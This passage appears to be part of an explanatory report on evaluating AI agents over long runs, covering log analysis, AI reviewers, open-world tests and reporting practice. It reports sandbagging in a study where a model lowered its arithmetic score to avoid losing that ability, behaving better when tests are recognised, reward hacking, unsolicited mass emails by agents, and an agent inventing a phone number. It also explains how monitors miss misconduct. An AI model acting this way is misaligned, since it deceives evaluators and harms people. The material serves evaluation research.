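The results from Needham and colleagues slightly support the view that models recognise agent tests more easily than conversational ones, but they don't isolate the effect of length, because agent records also differ from conversations in their tools, instructions and tasks. A clearer experiment would place the same decision after ten minutes, two hours and two days of otherwise similar work, then measure the model's suspicion that it is being tested and its behaviour. It would also need matching records of real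 work, because a model may become more suspicious over time even when it isn't being tested.

### Typical conduct and best effort

Tests of safe behaviour are meant to show what a model will typically do in use. They therefore understate misbehaviour when a model behaves better because it recognises the test. Suppose a model recognises 60% of tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real. The evaluator would record misbehaviour in 2% of tests. In real use, if the model rarely suspected a test, the rate would be close to 5%.

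Tests can also overstate how often a model misbehaves. A model that recognises an obviously fictional scenario may treat it as a story and do something it wouldn't do to real people. Misbehaviour in such a test is a reason to investigate, but the rate may be different in real use. Making scenarios more realistic helps with both problems. Evaluators can also compare rates between runs in which the model seems to suspect a test and runs in which it doesn't, though the second group will include runs in which the model was suspicious but didn't say so.

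A capability test is meant to measure a model's best effort, so it matters much less whether the model knows it is being tested. The danger is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave models an arithmetic test. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet also came across a document saying that a high score would lead developers to remove its arithmetic ability, its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%.

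That experiment shows that a model can sandbag, but it provides little evidence of how often models do so in ordinary tests, because it gave the model an unusually clear motive. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a check on a real release, GPT-5. METR used an AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. METR also asked OpenAI to answer a checklist about whether the results could be misleading.

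Reading the reasoning works only if the model writes down its intentions. The models in Thaman's reward-hacking study did not always write theirs down, and a model that was hiding its ability might do so even less often. Evaluators can also train the model briefly on examples of good performance. If its score jumps after far too few examples to teach the skill, the model probably already had the ability.

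This is much easier for arithmetic than for a week-long project, where good examples are scarce and a poor result has many innocent explanations. An agent that stops on the third day may have run out of context, misunderstood the goal or chosen to quit, and its final score would be the same in each case.

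## Methods designed for long runs

Evaluators of long runs increasingly use logs as evidence alongside scores, because a log can often show why an agent stopped partway through a project when the score can't. A log is the full record of a run, including the instructions, every action and its result, any visible reasoning, the final submission and the grader's verdict. Evaluators have also developed ways to test agents on tasks that are too open-ended for an automatic grader or too expensive to repeat often.

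### Reading logs systematically

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for log analysis, which work as a procedure:

1. Choose a validity target. The analysis can test whether scores reflect capability, whether the capability carries over to real use, or whether the agent did anything dangerous along the way.
2. Confirm that the logs contain everything the question requires. To judge whether an agent broke the rules, for example, a reviewer needs the full instructions it received.
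3. Write a rubric for labelling the behaviour, then compare the labels with human judgments on logs that played no part in writing the rubric.
4. Measure how the labels relate to success and failure.

Which errors matter most depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. An evaluator checking whether a coding agent ever deletes a database can tolerate some false alarms, because people can easily review a handful of flagged cases. Measuring how much a behaviour affects success requires limiting both false alarms and missed cases.

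In the fourth step, the evaluator first counts how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. If nearly all the reward hacking occurs in runs that fail anyway, it can't have inflated the score much. The evaluator can then compare success rates with and without the behaviour. Suppose agents that write their own tests succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%. Writing tests may not explain the difference, because agents may write them mainly for tasks they already understand. Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one.

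They tried the procedure on τ-bench's airline tasks, where the agent must follow a written policy. They first looked for tasks that agents almost never completed and that more capable agents failed relatively often, since a grader that rejects correct work can produce this pattern. Two language models then read the instructions, the log, the agent's submission and the official answer, but not the verdict, and judged whether the submission deserved to pass. Finally, the researchers checked each question by hand.

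A review found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading. Excluding these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%.

These averages imply a pass^5 of only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so the original score greatly understated the agents' consistency. The corrected score may be slightly too high, because looking for faults mainly where agents fail is less likely to catch faults that let bad work pass. Zhu and colleagues' do-nothing agent showed that the airline tasks also have faults of that kind. The diagnosis of the failed tasks looks sound, though, since another team had already found many of the same problems.

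The logs also showed a fourfold difference in how often GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models with similar scores, gave in to pushy customers. That comparison covers only 13 tasks, so the ratio is rough.

Kirgis and colleagues defend log analysis against the objection that only the result matters, even if the agent reached it by an unexpected route. They argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict what will happen elsewhere, and a success that depends on a quirk of the test may disappear after a small change to the scaffold or environment. I find this convincing for benchmarks, but the objection has some force when the task is the real job. A company that wants a working program may not care how the agent wrote it, provided the agent broke no rules and the program keeps working.

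### Language models as reviewers

People can't read every long log. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research evaluation that generated almost 13 million tokens. One person would need about 650 hours to read them, at three quarters of a word per token and 250 words per minute. Kapoor and colleagues report that some transcripts run to hundreds of millions of tokens. Evaluators therefore use language models to find the passages that people should check.

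Having a model review the logs adds to the cost of an evaluation, but usually much less than extra runs would. An agent rereads its conversation at every step, while a reviewer needs to read it only a few times. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps that each add 1,000 tokens. Without compaction, the agent processes about 500 million tokens, while a reviewer that reads the finished log five times processes five million. Kirgis and colleagues also argue that recognising a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task, so a model can competently review work it couldn't do reliably itself.

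Automated reviewers still make many mistakes. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study in which AI reviewers caught about 98% of reward hacking but missed some subtle cases. They caught 71–81% of sandbagging, though all of the sandbagging examples were synthetic. About three in five of the reviewers' flags were false alarms.

The proportion of flags that are false alarms depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a reviewer catches 98% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 20% of runs involve cheating, about 83% of the reviewer's flags are correct. That falls to about 17% if only 1% of runs involve cheating.

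Longer logs make false alarms more likely. A model that can take in a million tokens at once has to review a 300-million-token log in 300 parts. If each part has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 95% of honest runs will contain at least one. A flag on the whole run then means very little, so people have to check the individual passages.

Splitting the log can also hide misconduct. An agent might copy a test file on Monday and use it on Thursday, and neither action would look suspicious on its own. The reviewer can carry notes from part to part, but it may leave out a detail that matters later. To estimate how much a reviewer misses, people need to read a random sample of the runs it didn't flag, as well as the flagged ones.

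An evaluator's choice of reviewing model, instructions and label definitions can also affect the result, and someone who tries several combinations may settle on the one that supports the conclusion they expected. Pilditch and colleagues built Transect, a software package for analysing long runs, partly to limit this problem. The package stores the task context and behaviour labels in a reusable configuration and links every label to the passage that supports it. AISI's *Transect* (2026) advises reviewers to check both those passages and how the automated analysis produced its labels.

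In the 13-million-token evaluation, Transect divided the agents' work into phases and showed that they spent most of their effort on operational work and writing the paper. There was little sign of sustained hypothesis development, although the agents may have formed hypotheses without writing them down. A grade for the finished paper might not have revealed this pattern.

Reading a log afterwards can't prevent harm during the run. Kapoor and colleagues note that agents in AI Village, a project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. They recommend having a second agent monitor the first and alert people while there is still time to intervene.

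### One long task in the real world

An open-world evaluation gives an agent one or a few long tasks in a realistic setting, and people judge it mainly by reading what it did. Kapoor and colleagues classify evaluations along five dimensions. None is decisive by itself, and an evaluation can count as open-world without meeting all five. Their own test of an iPhone app and Anthropic's C compiler project both qualify, although they differ on several dimensions:

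| Dimension | iPhone app | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Openness: does the agent deal with live services or users? | Yes, including Apple's review process | No, the agents worked in a sandbox |
| Complexity and duration | About 45 minutes of work, then a ten-day wait | Weeks of agent time |
| Number of tasks | One | One |
| Can people help with incidental obstacles? | Yes, five interventions | Yes |
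| Method of evaluation | Close reading of the logs, plus whether Apple accepted the app | Qualitative assessment |

In the first test of a project called CRUX, researchers asked an agent to build a simple app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the work around it, such as handling certificates, hosting a privacy policy and completing Apple's forms. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, with its own virtual Mac and accounts for email, code hosting and Apple's developer service. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work. Two dry runs that stopped before submission exposed several faults.

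In the main run, the agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, with $25 going to development and submission and the rest to checking whether Apple had reached a decision. Partway through, without being asked, the agent delegated the checks to sub-agents and shortened its memory files, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days at the original rate would have cost about $8,400.

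People intervened five times. Four of the interventions were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' own approval step and a crash of the OpenClaw software. Kapoor and colleagues count only the other one as avoidable. In that case, the agent couldn't find login details it had already received, asked for help, and then found a key that let it continue.

They acknowledge that classifying the crash as an infrastructure fault was a judgment call. The classification makes sense if the claim is about the model. If the claim is about the complete agent, including its scaffold, the crash should arguably count as an avoidable intervention, bringing the total to two. A detailed record lets readers calculate either total.

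The logs also showed that the agent invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for one. The researchers had told the agent that it was in a test and that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to make up the number. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and its store screenshot had formatting errors.

The test shows that an agent could get a simple app through Apple's process with very little help. But it is weak evidence about long software projects, because the agent spent nearly all of the ten days waiting. Apple's reviewers also raised no substantive objections, so the test couldn't show how the agent would respond to a rejection.

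Anthropic's compiler project is better evidence about sustained programming. A team of Claude agents wrote a C compiler for about $20,000, and it could compile the Linux kernel. Some observers saw months of expert work done in days, while others pointed out how far the compiler fell short of what a competent compiler engineer would produce.

Both reactions are reasonable, because the project shows that agents can work productively for a long time towards a precise goal, but not that their code is ready for everyday use. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators specify in advance what a success would demonstrate. They compare the project with Cursor's effort to build a web browser, which left the same ambiguity.

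### The case against single demonstrations

A single run provides little evidence about reliability. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below about 2.5%. Kapoor and colleagues accept this limitation and argue that open-world evaluations should show what agents can do under favourable conditions. Such evaluations can give institutions early warning. For example, the researchers gave Apple four weeks' notice before publishing that agents might soon be able to submit apps in large numbers.

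Selective publication makes single successes harder to interpret. If ten teams each attempt a project with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. Readers who hear only about the success will overestimate how often agents can do such work. Evaluators can reduce this problem by announcing the task before the run and reporting every attempt. When repeated runs are affordable, Kapoor and colleagues also recommend reporting the success rate for a given budget or the chance of at least one success in many attempts.

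Open-world evaluations are poorly suited to ranking models, since the difference between two runs of one agent can exceed the difference between two agents. Live websites also change, so a later team may be unable to repeat the test. Kapoor and colleagues recommend these evaluations as a complement to benchmarks and don't claim to solve either problem. Publishing the logs lets other researchers check the conclusions drawn from a run, even when they can't repeat it.

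Human help can also make an agent's results harder to interpret. Solving a CAPTCHA for an agent removes an obstacle that may be unrelated to its programming ability, while suggesting how to fix a bug does part of the programming. Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to record when, why and how people intervened, but evaluators can't always tell from a record what the agent would have done without help. When the effect is unclear, an evaluator could save the agent's state before helping, then let a second copy continue alone.

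### Progress against resources

Some long tasks have no natural pass mark but produce a score that agents can keep improving. The NanoGPT speedrun, for example, is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. An evaluator can give an agent the current training program, let it experiment, and record its best result after each hour or each $100 spent. Plotting these results shows partial progress and how soon the agent stops improving.

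METR uses a constrained version called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, which was one of five tasks in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR (2026)). In a later evaluation, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on work with checkable results. METR based this judgment mainly on the speedrun and information from Anthropic. A strong result on one optimisation task can support a claim about similar tasks, but it can't show whether a model chooses worthwhile research questions. METR has also used Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report (METR (2026)). Sunlight covers more of a researcher's work, but someone has to judge the report.

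Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* shows how much a single cut-off can hide. The company ran 18 models for a total of 153 runs on a version of the task in which agents improve the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Fewer training steps are better. The starting program needed 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Five of the models got these results:

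| Model | Steps at 24 hours | Best result, in steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Days listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 | 3,058 | 33.6% | 3.4 |

Kimi K3 was behind GPT-5.6 Sol Pro at 24 hours but finished well ahead after a similar number of days, so a one-day test would have ranked them in the opposite order. Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 is harder to interpret because Fable ran for three times as many days. At 24 hours, Fable had closed 41% of the gap and Opus 36%. Fable's final lead was much larger, but only a comparison at equal time or cost could show how much of it the extra days explain.

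Closing 81.7% of the gap also doesn't mean doing 81.7% of the work that people did, because early improvements are often easier to find than later ones. The last fifth of the gap may take more effort than the rest. The agents had no internet access, but they may have learned about earlier records during training. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs, and the techniques that worked resembled ones already in the research literature.

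As with *EdgeBench*'s best-so-far scores, luck can also make these curves rise, so the evaluator should rerun the chosen programs before drawing them.

Adding a curve for human experts makes the results easier to interpret. Suppose experts shorten training by 1% for every $1,000 spent. An agent shortens it by 3% with its first $1,000 and by another 1% with its second, then stops improving. The agent is ahead until the budget reaches $4,000, where both have achieved 4%, and the experts do better above that. The budgets have to include computing costs as well as wages and tokens, because an agent that runs many experiments may look cheap if the evaluator counts only its tokens.

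### Starting from the middle

Milestone estimates rely on runs that start partway through a task, and evaluators can also use such runs as standalone tests. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turns the history of the NanoGPT speedrun into 19 such tasks. In each, the agent receives the training program behind one human record and must reproduce the next improvement. The agent may also get a hint in one of three formats, ranging from pseudocode to a description like one in a research paper.

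This design lets an evaluator test an agent on a late improvement even if the agent could never have found the earlier ones. It can also show whether the agent fails because it lacks the idea or because it can't implement the idea. But success on all 19 tasks wouldn't show that the agent could have produced the whole series by itself, because every task starts from a working program that people had already written.

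The source of a midpoint can bias the estimate for the whole task. Suppose an agent reaches the halfway point in 50% of its runs. In half of those, its code is tidy and it finishes 80% of the time. In the other half, its code is messy and it finishes 20% of the time. Its overall success rate is 25%, but the estimate depends on where the second half starts:

| Source of the midpoint | Success rate in the second half | Estimate for the whole task |
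|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the agent's own midpoints | 50% | 25% |
| The agent's own midpoints, from successful runs only | 68% | 34% |
| Equally tidy code from a person or stronger agent | 80% | 40% |

Starting from someone else's work can also make the second half harder. If the agent has to work out unfamiliar code and finishes in only 30% of runs, the estimate falls to 15%. An agent continuing its own run may have useful notes about what it has already tried, which someone else's code doesn't provide. However, Sinha and colleagues' experiments suggest that a clean midpoint removes one source of errors, since models that saw their own earlier mistakes made more new ones.

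To avoid these biases, the evaluator can save the agent's state at a fixed point in several ordinary runs, including those that are going badly, and start several continuations from each. The saved state has to include the conversation and memory files as well as the code. This can save money when results vary most after that point, but it doesn't help much if the agent rarely reaches it.

The evaluator can also score the stages of a full run separately. This shows where runs fail and needs no artificial starting point, but it saves no money. Scores for later stages cover only the runs that reached them, which may have had easier tasks or a better start. Multiplying stage scores to estimate a success rate has the same problems as milestone estimates.

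### Comparing people with different models

METR's November 2026 pilot also measures progress over time, but for people working with AI. On the same task, people using Fable 5 reached the result that people using Opus 4.6 had reached after eight hours, and did so about 1.8 times as fast.

Without a fixed task, people with a better model might choose different work, such as jobs that suit it. Giving everyone an AI model also makes it easier to recruit a representative group, since people who rely on AI may refuse to join a study that could make them work without it. But because everyone had AI, the pilot can't measure how much either model helps compared with working without one. Fable 5's total speedup would be about 3.6-fold if Opus 4.6 had already doubled people's speed, but only 1.8-fold if Opus 4.6 had made no difference.

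The speed-up also depends on the finishing point. When progress slows towards the end, a small improvement in the script can take hours of extra work, so the same study might give a different ratio at four hours than at eight. Because METR counted active human time, the ratio doesn't measure savings in computing costs or waiting time. A model that works for an hour while its user does something else could save human labour without finishing the project any sooner.

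This kind of study is expensive for long projects. Paying 20 people $150 an hour costs $24,000 for an eight-hour task and $120,000 for a forty-hour one. Someone who has already done the task also can't repeat it as a newcomer, so the evaluator has to recruit new people for each comparison.

### A reporting checklist

Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly every published open-world evaluation left out something important. Some didn't define what they measured, and others didn't report human interventions, didn't publish logs, or didn't give the cost alongside the result. The checklist below includes these items and others that long runs require.

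Evaluators have to record some of this during the run, including the logs and the reason for each restart of the agent, because they can't reconstruct it afterward. Intervals can be recalculated months later.

| What to report | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| The claim that a success would support, written before the run | A working demonstration presented as evidence of production quality |
| Task length, and whether it comes from timed attempts or an estimate | A long time horizon that depends on a few guesses |
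| Exact model, scaffold, prompts, settings and handling of memory | A change of scaffold mistaken for progress in the model |
| Run dates, software versions, machine limits and benchmark version | Scores from different tests treated as comparable |
| Limits on time, tokens and money, actual spending, and results at several budgets | Slow successes recorded as inability |
| All planned, finished, broken and restarted runs, including earlier attempts | Selective reporting, or a bias towards quick runs |
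| Numbers of tasks and runs, with an interval and the set of tasks it covers | Luck mistaken for a difference between agents |
| How the grader works, and how often experts disagree with it on samples of passes and fails | Bad work accepted or good work rejected |
| The score under each treatment of suspicious runs | A result that depends on how the evaluator counts cheating |
| Websites and files within the agent's reach, and tests of the isolation | Answers the agent found instead of working out |
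| Every human intervention, with its time, reason and content | Human work credited to the agent |
| The source of any midpoint or earlier work | A head start the agent couldn't have given itself |
| Who or what reviewed the logs, the rubric, and estimated rates of missed cases and false alarms | "No cheating found" mistaken for "no cheating" |
| Where outsiders can examine the logs and final work, with sensitive parts removed | Mistakes the original team overlooked |
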